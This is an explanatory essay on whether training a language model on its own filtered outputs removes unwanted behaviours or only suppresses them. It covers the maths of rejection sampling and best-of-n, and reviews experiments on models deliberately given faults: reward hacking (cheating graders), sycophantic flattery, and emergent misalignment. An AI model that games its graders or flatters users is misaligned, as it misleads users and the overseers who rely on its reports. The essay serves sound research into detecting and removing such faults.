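# Does training on a model's own filtered outputs remove behaviors or only suppress them?

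## The training loop and what would count as removal

In filtered self-training, developers give a large language model a batch of prompts, collect its answers, discard those that fail a check and train the model further on the rest. Much published work uses the method to raise scores in mathematics, programming and other fields where a program can check the answer. It can also target an unwanted behavior, if the check rejects answers that show it. If the trained model then shows the behavior less often, this could mean that the training removed the behavior, or only that the behavior became rarer on prompts like the ones the developers used.

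### Sample, filter, fine-tune, repeat

Suppose users show a chat assistant business plans with an obvious flaw, and in three answers out of ten it praises the plan without mentioning the flaw. This is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user or an authority even when they are wrong. The developers write 1,000 prompts of this kind and sample 16 answers to each. A second model reads all 16,000 answers and discards the flattering ones, leaving about 11,200. The share that passes, here 70%, is the acceptance rate. The developers train the assistant on the remaining answers, sample again from the new version, and repeat the process as often as they like.

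Lambert (2026) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers typically generate 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt and rank them with a reward model (a network trained to score answers). They can then keep the best answer to each prompt or the best answers overall. In Lambert's worked example, with five prompts and four answers to each, keeping the best overall selects two answers to one prompt and none to another. If the filter targets flattery, this method would tend to drop the prompts on which the assistant nearly always flatters. Keeping the best answer to each prompt would retain those prompts, but the answer kept would be the least bad of several flattering ones.

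A language model handles text in tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word. Training adjusts its weights, billions of stored numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. The network combines each incoming text with the weights through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results, called activations, differ for every text. The network then assigns an output probability to each token that might come next. Software draws one token at random, according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can get a frank answer now and a flattering one a minute later.

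Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights. For each kept answer, the training program computes the probability the model gave to each token and shifts the weights slightly to raise those probabilities. Developers usually leave the prompt out of this calculation so that the model learns to produce answers, not questions. They also take steps ten to a hundred times smaller than in the original training, according to Lambert.

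Nothing in this procedure refers to flattery. The discarded answers never enter the training, and they lose probability only because the kept ones gain it and the total cannot exceed one. Many settings of the weights would give the same improved probabilities on those 1,000 prompts. Some would remove whatever produced the flattery, while others would leave it intact but outweighed by something else whenever the prompt looks like a business plan. The training does not directly favor removing the source of the flattery over outweighing it.

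The filter also catches only the faults it was designed to detect. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that had inherited a habit of speaking its private reasoning aloud, with lines such as "I need to wait for the full sentence". The rejection filter discarded 34% of the model's fresh samples for this fault, while a broader detector flagged 61%. If the broader detector was right, many samples with the fault passed the filter and went back into the training data.

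### The variants and where developers use them

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is filtered self-training in which a reward model or checker selects the outputs to keep. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a standard method for training agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. In software work, the checker is often a set of tests, which filters out any run whose final code fails.

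Expert iteration repeats the process in rounds, each sampling from the latest model. Real projects follow this definition loosely. *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a model to turn program specifications into formal ones, ran three rounds and accepted 4,960 of 12,225 attempts, about 41%. Only the last round sampled from a model trained on data from the earlier rounds. An attempt could also include several repairs made with access to a judge's objections, and some repaired outputs became training examples presented as first attempts.

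That last step comes close to self-distillation, training a model to reproduce its own outputs or output probabilities, often produced under a different prompt. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the teacher is the same model with privileged information in its prompt, such as an expert's solution. The flattering assistant could serve as its own teacher if its prompt told it to be blunt about flaws. Training would then make its answers without that instruction more like its answers with it, and no filter would be needed. Lambert reports that the coding company Cursor used a version of this for its Composer 2.5 model. In Cursor's version, a judging step looks for common bugs in the model's own runs and inserts a hint, and the model learns from the probabilities it produces with the hint.

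The names don't reliably indicate what a team did. *Athanor* (2026), a study of AI agents that run training research, uses all three terms for the same procedure. It is safer to check who wrote the training text, under what prompt, and which weights were then trained on it.

Some of the best-known cases differ from the loop described above on the last of those questions. Meta's Llama 2-Chat fits the loop well. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes refining it over several rounds with rejection sampling and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs directly). The Chinese company DeepSeek instead went back to an older model when it built its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team sampled answers from a version that had already gone through reinforcement learning, kept about 600,000 correct ones, and added about 200,000 examples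 of other kinds, partly from an earlier model's training set. It then trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that existed before all of this training, on the mixture. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) reports the same method with about a million filtered examples. A fault that arose during reinforcement learning is not in the older weights, so it can reach the new model only through the text used to train it.

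Some developers have since moved part of this work to other models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a student model that writes its own training text (on-policy data), while more than ten specialist teacher models supply the probabilities it should match. Because the teachers set the standard for a good answer, a behavior that fades under such training is weak evidence about what self-training alone can do.

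How much the loop changes a model also depends on how many outputs there are to discard. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) compared a three-stage pipeline with and without its rejection-sampling stage. A model with 8 billion weights scored 31.0% before that stage, and finished the pipeline at 42.8% with it and 37.1% without it. A model with 27 billion weights was already at 79.0%, and finished at 79.6% with the stage and 78.8% without it. The difference was smaller for the larger model probably because a model that is mostly right leaves few wrong answers to filter out. For the same reason, the loop may do little about rare faults. If an assistant flatters once in a thousand answers, the filtered data is almost identical to the unfiltered data.

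### Knowledge, ability and disposition

"Removing flattery" could mean removing the assistant's knowledge of what flattery is and which compliments people like to hear, its ability to write flattering text, or its disposition to flatter. The disposition is a tendency that shows up across many situations, including ones that nobody tested.

Developers who filter out flattering answers normally want to change only the model's disposition to flatter. They still want it to write a gushing toast for a retirement party or explain how a con artist charms a victim. So flattery on request doesn't mean the training failed. Praise given to a user who wants an honest opinion is stronger evidence of failure.

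With dangerous material, the aim is often the reverse. Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge or abilities, such as facts useful for building a weapon, so that it fails even when a user asks directly. Unlearning research has produced useful ways to tell loss from concealment, but its results don't automatically apply to tendencies. Even if a fact survives training, a tendency might not survive similar training, and it may be spread over the network quite differently.

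### Removal, suppression and the clean control

Defining removal to mean that nothing can ever make the model show the behavior again is too strict, because almost no model could pass. Researchers routinely use small sets of examples to teach models faults they never had, and anyone who holds the weights can do the same. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, warn that further fine-tuning could undo the safety protections of a publicly released model. Under this definition, even a model that had never flattered anyone would count as only suppressing flattery, because it could be trained to flatter.

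One workable standard is to compare the treated model with a control, a similar model that never acquired the behavior. The behavior has been removed if changed prompts, internal readings and further training all fail to distinguish the treated model from the control. It has been suppressed if it is rarer in ordinary use but returns more easily than it would appear in the control. A treated model could also meet neither definition, for example if internal readings distinguish it from the control but the behavior returns no faster than it would appear in the control.

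Any finding of removal in this sense is provisional, since a better test could still reveal a difference. Fine-tuning also changes a model whether or not it had a fault, so for the comparison to be fair, the control should go through the same rounds of filtered self-training.

Finding a control is often the hard part. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) compares how models relearn material after unlearning, and its "gold standard" is a model pretrained on data without the target material. Building one means pretraining a second model, which is practical for small networks but rarely for commercial ones. A control for flattery may be nearly impossible to build, because ordinary human writing is full of it.

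DeepSeek-R1 shows the difficulty in a real product. Its developers filtered out training samples whose reasoning mixed languages, and an earlier stage of reinforcement learning had also aimed at consistent language. Guo and colleagues still list language mixing among the finished model's limitations. When asked a question in a language other than English or Chinese, it might reason and answer in English. They suspect this comes from the base model, which learned mainly from those two languages. This is plausible, but without a comparable base model that never mixed languages, we can't tell how much of the old tendency survived the filtering and how much any model with that training history would show.

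### Three ways to look for a difference

The easiest test is to change the prompts. Researchers reword the request, move it to a new setting or add cues from the situations in which the behavior first appeared, and see whether it comes back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment (broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example), so that it shows up only when such cues are present.

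Internal readings measure a model's activations instead of its answers. A researcher might train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to detect when the assistant is about to flatter. A clean control also represents the concept of flattery, so only a difference between the assistant and the control counts as evidence.

The third is a relearning test, in which researchers fine-tune the treated model on examples of the old behavior and measure how fast it returns. If the treated model goes back to its old rate of flattery after training on 200 flattering answers, while the control needs 2,000 to reach that rate, the treated model evidently kept something of the old behavior. If both need 2,000, this test gives no sign of suppression. The test is little use when the control picks up the behavior after a handful of examples, because the treated model then has little room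 to be faster.

### Faults that researchers implant on purpose

Most of the direct evidence comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault so that they can test treatments on it. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, note that with naturally occurring faults the truth is often unknown and other influences are hard to control. They made 108 model organisms from open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Researchers can also start a clean control from the same model as it was before they implanted the fault.

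Their sycophantic models show how narrow the implanting can be. The training examples were arithmetic exchanges in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. The user was always right in these examples, but the researchers tested the models with users who were wrong and counted how often the models agreed. They then trained the faulty models on targets the models had produced themselves, and compared the rates before and after. When Africa and Mani write that a method "suppresses" a fault, they mean that the fault's rate fell by more than a set margin. Such a fall is compatible with both removal and suppression in the comparative sense.

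The main weakness of model organisms is that an implanted fault may be encoded differently in the network from one that arose naturally. Africa and Mani implanted theirs through low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. A commercial assistant's flattery may draw on patterns in billions of pages of human writing, strengthened by raters who preferred agreeable answers, and it may be bound up with politeness and other traits that the developers want to keep. A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, cited in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), similarly claims in its title that realistic reward hacking (exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing what was meant) induces "different and deeper misalignment".

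If natural faults are harder to remove than implanted ones, experiments on implanted faults will make filtered self-training look more thorough than it is. They could also make it look less thorough, since a short, intense course of bad examples might leave a cruder fault that is harder to remove than one learned from mixed human text. Failing to remove an implanted fault still shows that the method can fail, but removing one is weaker evidence about faults that developers did not plant.

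## What filtering does to the probabilities of a model's answers

A short formula gives the mix of answers in the data after one round of filtering, whether a fault arose naturally or researchers implanted it. That mix is the target for training, but the trained model may not reproduce it. The formula gives no target for prompts outside the data.

### The target of the training

Write x for a prompt, y for a complete answer, and p(y|x) for the probability that the model gives that answer. Let a(x,y) be the probability that the filter accepts it. This is 1 or 0 for a strict checker, and something in between for a judge that makes random mistakes. The acceptance rate on the prompt is

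Z(x) = Σ p(y|x) a(x,y), summed over all answers y.

Among the answers that pass, y turns up with probability

q(y|x) = p(y|x) a(x,y) / Z(x).

Russo (2026) explains in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* why fine-tuning moves a model toward q. Training raises the probability of the kept answers, and q is the distribution that makes those answers most probable on average. With unlimited samples and a flexible enough model, one round of training would produce exactly q.

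In the flattery example, 70% of answers passed. A perfect filter would reduce the probability of each flattering answer to zero and multiply the probability of each frank answer by 1/0.7, or about 1.43. A frank answer that was three times as likely as another would stay three times as likely. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove the same result for an idealized step of reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*.

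The formula also applies to each token. Training multiplies the probability of each possible next token by the chance that an answer continuing with that token will pass, divided by the chance that an answer will pass given only the text before it. If answers that open with "What a fantastic idea" pass 14% of the time, against 70% for all answers, training makes that opening a fifth as likely, even though some frank answers also begin with it.

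A round of filtering can change a model more when its answers vary more in their chance of being accepted. Russo gives the example of a model that picks evenly between two actions, which succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One round raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the way to the 50.5% it would reach by always picking the better action. If a model always does the same thing, filtering has no alternatives to select from, which fits Africa and Mani's finding that self-distillation fails on fully deterministic faults.

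The usual measure of how far q is from p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over q of the logarithm of q/p. With a strict filter, q/p is 1/Z for every kept answer, so the divergence is −log Z, as Huang and colleagues show. Using natural logarithms, it is 0.36 on a prompt where 70% of answers pass and 4.6 on one where 1% do. The change is therefore largest on the prompts where the model flatters most often.

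### The link to reinforcement learning

Training on an answer moves the weights along the gradient of log p(y|x), the direction that raises its log-probability fastest. Suppose the developers skip the filter and train on everything the model writes. The average push is then

Σ p(y|x) ∇ log p(y|x) = Σ ∇p(y|x) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities add up to one whatever the weights are. Unfiltered training on a model's own samples has no direction on average.

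Training on unfiltered outputs can still change the model, because each batch is a random sample and so each step shifts the weights. Huang and colleagues study a loop that samples from the latest model at every step, and prove that under a condition on the curvature the answers become less varied on average. Their experiments showed the same decline, even when they reversed the sign so that training lowered the probability of the sampled answers. This drift could make a rare fault disappear or become common without any filter. Showing that a filter removed a fault therefore requires a comparison run without the filter.

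With the filter in place, the average push over the kept answers is

Σ q(y|x) ∇ log p(y|x) = (1/Z) Σ a(x,y) ∇p(y|x) = ∇Z / Z = ∇ log Z.

The first training step follows the gradient of log Z, where Z is the acceptance rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for pass-or-fail checks and compares it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which follows the gradient of Z itself. The two gradients point in the same direction for any single prompt, but log Z gives 100 times as much weight as ordinary reinforcement learning to a prompt with a 1% acceptance rate, and only twice as much to a prompt with a 50% rate.

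A real run can follow either of the two, depending on how the developers weight the prompts. If every prompt counts equally, for instance because they keep one passing answer to each, the run follows log Z. If they pool all the passing answers, a prompt with a 70% pass rate supplies 70 times as many examples as one with a 1% pass rate. The factor 1/Z then cancels, and the first step is the ordinary reinforcement-learning step. Pooling therefore gives less weight to the prompts on which the fault is most common, much as keeping the best answers overall does.

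After the first step of a round, the weights have changed but the data still come from the old model. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that later steps therefore keep fitting the same fixed q. A derivation in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) helps explain why this still works. Apart from constants, the average log-probability of the kept answers is a lower bound on the acceptance rate. The bound equals the rate at the start of the round, so any rise in the bound guarantees some rise in the rate on the training prompts, given enough samples.

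Wang and colleagues also analyze many rounds of training in a simplified model that chooses among a fixed set of answers. The model converges on the best answer, and its shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of steps. If the best answer starts out rare, a model that resamples after every step can keep giving mediocre answers for a very long time. Training longer on each batch before resampling avoids this delay, which could matter for a stubborn fault, where the good answer is rare.

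### Keeping the best of n

Many developers rank answers instead of passing or failing them. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact target for this case. Let F(y) be the probability that a random answer scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers tie, the best of n samples is y with probability

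F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

If the reward model scores every flattering answer below every frank one, the best of n samples is flattering only when all n are. With 16 samples, this happens about four times in a billion on a prompt where 30% of the model's answers are flattering, and 85% of the time on a prompt where 99% are.

Researchers long calculated the KL divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n−1)/n, which is 1.84 for 16 samples. Beirami and colleagues show that this formula gives an upper limit. If a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other, the true value never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, regardless of the number of samples. The formula is close to exact when a model has many possible answers and each is unlikely. In that case, best-of-16 moves the model much further than a strict filter with a 70% acceptance rate, for which the divergence was 0.36. Much of the extra movement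 is unrelated to flattery, because the ranking also selects among the frank answers for other qualities that the reward model scores highly.

### Three rounds with an imperfect filter

Suppose an assistant flatters in 20% of its answers, and the filter accepts every frank answer and 10% of the flattering ones. The developers sample 16,000 answers per round, and each round of training fits q exactly.

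| Round | Flattering answers sampled | Flattering answers kept | Acceptance rate | Flattery after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,200 | 320 | 82.0% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 390 | 39 | 97.8% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 99.8% | 0.025% |

Each round divides the odds of flattery by ten, from 1 in 4 to 1 in 40, 1 in 400 and 1 in 4,000, but they never reach zero. After two rounds, when about 0.25% of answers are flattering, the chance of at least one flattering answer in a thousand conversations is still about 92%. Even a perfect filter wouldn't produce an exact zero in practice, because the last step of a standard language model gives every token some positive probability.

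The correction also shrinks as the filtered behavior becomes rarer. In the third round, the filter removes 36 of 16,000 answers. The random drift that training on a model's own samples causes even without filtering could easily outweigh such a small difference.

The steady tenfold fall depends on the filter missing flattery at random. If the filter instead catches all the blatant flattery and none of the subtle kind, and a tenth of the flattery is subtle, the first round still lowers the rate from 20% to 2.4%. But all the remaining flattery is then subtle, so the filter rejects nothing and the rate stays at 2.4% in every later round. Real filters probably lie between these two cases, so a large fall in the first round doesn't reliably predict further falls.

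A filter that misses many cases also removes less of the behavior in the first round. If the broader detector in *Never Stop Thinking* was right and the rejection filter caught only real faults, a model that exactly fit the filtered answers would still have spoken its reasoning aloud in 41% of answers, down from 61%.

### Prompts with nothing to keep

If every answer to a prompt is bad, a perfect filter keeps none of them. Z is then zero, q is undefined, and the prompt contributes nothing to the training data.

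An overall acceptance rate doesn't show whether some prompts never draw a frank answer. In the example with 1,000 business plans and 16 answers to each, 11,200 of the 16,000 answers would pass if every prompt drew frank answers 70% of the time. The same number would pass if 800 prompts drew them 87.5% of the time and the other 200 never did. In the second case, exact fitting would remove the flattery from answers to the 800 prompts, but the data would contain no frank answers to the other 200. In another round, the acceptance rate would be 80%, and all the rejected answers would come from those 200 prompts, which would still have no accepted ones.

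Prompts that rarely draw a frank answer have the same problem. If a prompt draws one 1% of the time, 16 samples include at least one only 15% of the time. In the method that *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes, a prompt without a success gets no gradient. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in mathematics, where the model has no successful attempts to learn from on the problems that most need new reasoning. It argues that the model needs some outside structure, such as a planned sequence of problems, before it can learn from them.

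*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a general version of the limit. For a broad class of decision problems, repeated rounds converge on the best behavior that uses only actions the original model had some chance of taking. For a language model, this excludes nothing in theory, because every token has some probability. In practice, a team that samples 16 answers can train the model only on what appears in those 16. The extreme case is prompts containing a trigger the developers don't know about, because nobody samples answers to them.

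What happens on the uncovered prompts depends on generalization, meaning how far training on some prompts changes the answers to others.

### Why the model is not simply reweighted

If a model stored a separate table of probabilities for each prompt, training on 800 prompts would leave the other 200 exactly as they were. A network uses the same weights for all of them. A small training step of size η on answer y to prompt x changes the log-probability of another answer y′ to another prompt x′ by roughly

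η ∇ log p(y′|x′) · ∇ log p(y|x).

The dot is an inner product, which is large when the two gradients point the same way, zero when they are unrelated and negative when they oppose each other. Training on frank answers about business plans might therefore make the assistant franker about poems, have no effect on those answers or even make them more flattering. The reweighting formula doesn't determine which, because it contains no information about how the network represents the two prompts.

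Filtering can also worsen abilities that the filter doesn't target. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, to be more helpful and harmless. In each round they sampled several answers to every prompt, kept the one that a reward model scored highest and fine-tuned on it. The reward rose, but the model's scores in French-to-English translation and reading comprehension kept falling, and its scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. The model is old and small, so the losses may be larger or smaller in current models.

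The shared weights also affect the probabilities of answers to the training prompts. In the ideal update, accepted answers keep their relative probabilities, but Huang and colleagues found that correct answers became less varied in real reinforcement learning. They added a penalty for changing the relative probabilities of correct answers. This preserved much more of the variety but couldn't preserve all of it, partly because changing the probability of one answer also changes the probability of others.

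### New abilities or likelier answers

A related dispute in 2025 and 2026 is over whether a model that trains on its own attempts at mathematics or programming learns to solve new problems or only becomes more reliable on those it could already solve occasionally. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. On average, the first step of this method is the same as that of filtered self-training, but the method usually also lowers the probability of failed attempts.

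Researchers compare success in one attempt with success in many. If a model solves a problem with probability p, it solves it at least once in k independent attempts with probability 1 − (1−p)ᵏ. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem per attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that only makes solutions the model can already produce more likely should raise one-attempt success but have little effect on 256-attempt success.

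In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on 2,000 competition problems. The share of those problems it solved in one attempt rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On held-out problems from the same collection, one-attempt success rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and success within 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. In a separate comparison on a 30-problem contest, the trained model could solve 19 problems, all among the 23 the original model could solve. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on answers by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, stayed clearly ahead of its base model however many attempts both had.

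A more recent training run had a similar result. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B raised the success rate with one attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the rate with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. This is a single run, and the drop is small.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that the totals fall but dispute what this means. They followed problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, and some became solvable during ordinary training. The totals don't show this because a larger number of problems stopped being solvable. The researchers attribute the losses to training on problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem once in eight tries, it is almost certain to solve it within 256, so more training on that problem can't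 raise the total but can displace other solutions.

They then shifted the training toward problems that the model rarely or never solved. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, one-attempt success rose from 7.4% to 9.9% and 256-attempt success from 53.3% to 63.3%. GRPO, a standard method, raised one-attempt success to 10.8% but cut 256-attempt success to 46.7%. The test has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gain is three problems. On three larger tests, the new method left 256-attempt success within half a point of the original model's.

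These gains don't transfer directly to filtered self-training. When all of the model's sampled answers to a problem are wrong, Chen and colleagues' method lowers their probability, which shifts probability toward answers the model hasn't tried. Filtered self-training discards the wrong answers, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

Another objection is that many-attempt scores overstate the original model's ability, since it can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By that measure, the trained model kept a clear advantage on AIME 2025 but showed no improvement on another test, Minerva. Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by hand and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25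 hardest grade-school problems that their original model solved. The two checks used different models and problems, so both results could be right.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail all 256 attempts in a test 77% of the time. If training raises its chance to one in a hundred, the problem will probably move from "unsolvable" to "solvable", even though training only made an existing answer more likely. The same arithmetic applies to faults. A model that flatters once in a thousand answers will usually get through 256 test answers without flattering, so a clean result on that test can't distinguish it from a model that never flatters.

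*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning improved a model's behavior by changing its final output probabilities, without reshaping its internal representations of errors in arithmetic reasoning. If filtered self-training affects a tendency to flatter in the same way, flattery could become rare while whatever produced it stayed largely in place. But this result alone is weak evidence about flattery, because the study concerned arithmetic errors.

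## What happened when faulty models were trained on their own outputs

The reweighting formula describes an ideal training run. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, studied several hundred real runs, in which models with implanted faults trained on their own answers. Reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually became rarer, but sycophancy usually didn't. Even with the self-training method that worked best against reward hacking, the models still cheated about half the time on average.

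The experiments tested consistency training, a family of methods that train a model to give consistent outputs across samples or wordings. None of these methods is designed to detect the fault. The results therefore show what happens to a fault that developers aren't targeting, for example when a team filters for general quality and doesn't know that its model cheats. A filter built to catch the cheating might work better.

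### Four faults and seven ways to produce the data

In the first phase, the researchers implanted one of four faults in each model. They trained the reward-hacking models on about 1,000 examples of low-stakes cheating, then tested them on 24 tasks, such as choosing between a strict and a lenient grader. They trained the emergent misalignment models on 3,000 examples of risky financial advice, then asked them 56 open-ended questions, including what they would do as ruler of the world. The sycophancy models learned from only about 20 of the arithmetic exchanges.

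The fourth fault was a spurious correlation, a shortcut that works only in the training data. The models learned to treat any mention of ambiance in a restaurant review as a sign of a good rating. After this phase, the average fault rates were 76% for reward hacking, 18% for emergent misalignment, 78% for sycophancy and 40% for the spurious correlation.

In the second phase, each faulty model answered new prompts, 500 of them in the paper's worked example. In the third, the researchers fine-tuned the model on those answers and measured the fault again. The faulty model wrote all the training answers, but five methods produced or chose them differently:

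- Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token, according to the model itself.
- Diverse decoding writes one answer by always taking the likeliest token (greedy decoding), one by random sampling and one by beam search, which extends several partial answers at once. A small separate model picks the best.
- Multi-view consistency asks for the answer in three formats. It keeps the standard answer if GPT-4o-mini judges that it agrees with at least one of the other two.
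- Self-refinement has the model improve its own draft and trains on the new version.
- Self-rewarding has the model grade its answer from 0 to 5 and trains on the answer with the grade in front. It discards nothing.

For comparison, the researchers ran greedy self-training, which trains on one greedy answer per prompt with no selection. They also ran rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which an outside reward model chooses among several answers.

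Most of the work used five models with 7 to 20 billion weights and five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a run). Two versions of Llama-3.1-70B used one seed each. The paper's text gives a total of 602 runs, but its appendix tables add up to 682, apparently because the text includes only 80 of the 160 runs that used two further methods, which train on paired prompts. Those methods cut reward hacking by about 50 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 10 or more.

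### Which faults became rarer

The table gives the average change in each fault's rate, in percentage points, for the models with up to 20 billion weights. The figure in parentheses is the share of runs in which the rate fell.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −2.8 (44%) | 0.0 (45%) | +2.2 (28%) | +4.2 (12%) |
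| Diverse decoding | −27.7 (80%) | +0.2 (38%) | −3.9 (61%) | −1.7 (42%) |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 (44%) | −1.4 (74%) | +2.5 (36%) | +4.2 (20%) |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 (80%) | −5.3 (76%) | +0.1 (48%) | +7.8 (24%) |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 (40%) | −1.9 (68%) | −2.7 (60%) | +6.0 (24%) |
| Greedy self-training | −7.1 (70%) | −0.8 (80%) | +1.2 (40%) | −0.7 (30%) |
| Rejection sampling | −6.2 (65%) | −0.5 (75%) | +1.7 (40%) | +1.5 (10%) |

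Under rejection sampling, emergent misalignment fell in 15 of 20 runs, but only by half a percentage point on average, from a starting rate near 18%. The share of runs that improved can therefore make the effect look larger than it is, since the fault remained for practical purposes.

Severely misaligned answers may also be the hardest to reduce. Africa and Mani had a judge score answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and counted those below 30 as misaligned. When they rescored a subset of the runs, the share of misaligned answers fell by an average of 1.6 points with a cutoff of 20 and 6.7 points with a cutoff of 40. Part of this gap arises because fewer answers score below 20 to begin with.

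With diverse decoding, the average fall in reward hacking is 21.5 points across 27 runs in the main text, but 27.7 points across 25 runs in the appendix. The two extra runs appear to be the ones on the 70-billion-weight models. If so, reward hacking must have risen by about 56 points on average in those two runs. Across all five methods, reward hacking rose in all ten runs at that size, by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by 22 points. There was only one run per model and method, so these results support little more than caution about extrapolating from small models.

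Results also varied widely among the smaller models. Diverse decoding cut cheating by 61 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 45 on Mistral-7B and 37 on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Together with the overall average, these figures imply that cheating did not fall on net across the other two models, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-OSS-20B.

Sycophancy is similar. Across the five methods, it rose by 19.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, a base model with no training as an assistant, but barely changed (−0.2) on the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Since the average over all five models was only about +4, the other four must have averaged close to zero. The low shares in the table don't prove that sycophancy grew that often, because a run with no change also counts as one in which the fault didn't fall. For assistants, the safer reading is that training on their own answers left sycophancy roughly unchanged.

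### Selection or a shift in the data

Africa and Mani prove a simple result about when selection makes a fault more common. Let s be the score a method gives an answer, and η(s) the probability that an answer with that score is faulty. If the method draws k answers and keeps the one with the highest score, then

P(kept answer is faulty) = E[η(highest of k scores)].

Drawing more answers raises the highest score. If η rises with the score, selection increases the share of faulty answers in the data, and a larger k increases it further. Selection reduces that share if η falls with the score and leaves it unchanged if η is flat.

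Suppose half of an assistant's answers get a high score and half get a low score. It flatters in 40% of the high-scoring answers and 20% of the low-scoring ones, or 30% overall. The highest-scoring of three answers is then flattering 37.5% of the time. With 16 answers the figure is almost exactly 40%, and sampling more answers cannot raise it above 40%.

The rate of faulty behavior mostly varied little with an answer's score. For reward hacking in the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter model, for example, the rate of cheating ranged from 47% to 56% across ten groups of answers ordered by score, so choosing answers by that score could change the share of cheating in the training data by less than nine percentage points.

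The researchers also varied the number of candidates (k) on Llama-3.1-8B. With one candidate, and so no selection, the three methods they tried cut reward hacking by 15% to 22%. With 16 candidates, the cuts were 7% to 10%, and diverse decoding with two or four candidates increased reward hacking. These figures are useful only for their direction, because the paper gives a starting rate of 22.78% for this experiment but a rate of about 76% for the same kind of model elsewhere. It also reports a fall of 39% in a related experiment, which can't be in percentage points if the starting rate was 22.78%.

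Africa and Mani conclude from this that the main cause is a shift in the data as a whole, not the choice among candidates. Greedy self-training supports this conclusion because it doesn't choose among candidates, yet it reduced cheating more than three of the five methods did.

Training on samples from a model's exact probabilities does not shift the model in any direction on average, so the shift must have another source. The sampling settings could be that source. Programs often sample at a temperature T, which replaces each token's probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/T). They may also truncate, dropping the least likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.7, which several of the methods used, an opening with a 30% chance and one alternative appears in about 23% of samples, and greedy decoding would never produce it.

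*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows how much sampling settings can affect the result of training a model on its own outputs. The researchers sampled one program per problem from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at a chosen temperature and truncation, then fine-tuned the model on these programs without checking whether any of them worked. Its success rate on a programming test rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Changing the original model's temperature without training it raised the rate by only about one percentage point.

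Sampling at a temperature below one favors outputs that are already likely. The reward-hacking models cheated 76% of the time, so this effect would be expected to make them worse, but they improved. Random drift may account for some of the improvement. A recently implanted fault may also fade under almost any fine-tuning, and testing this would require a comparison with training on unrelated text.

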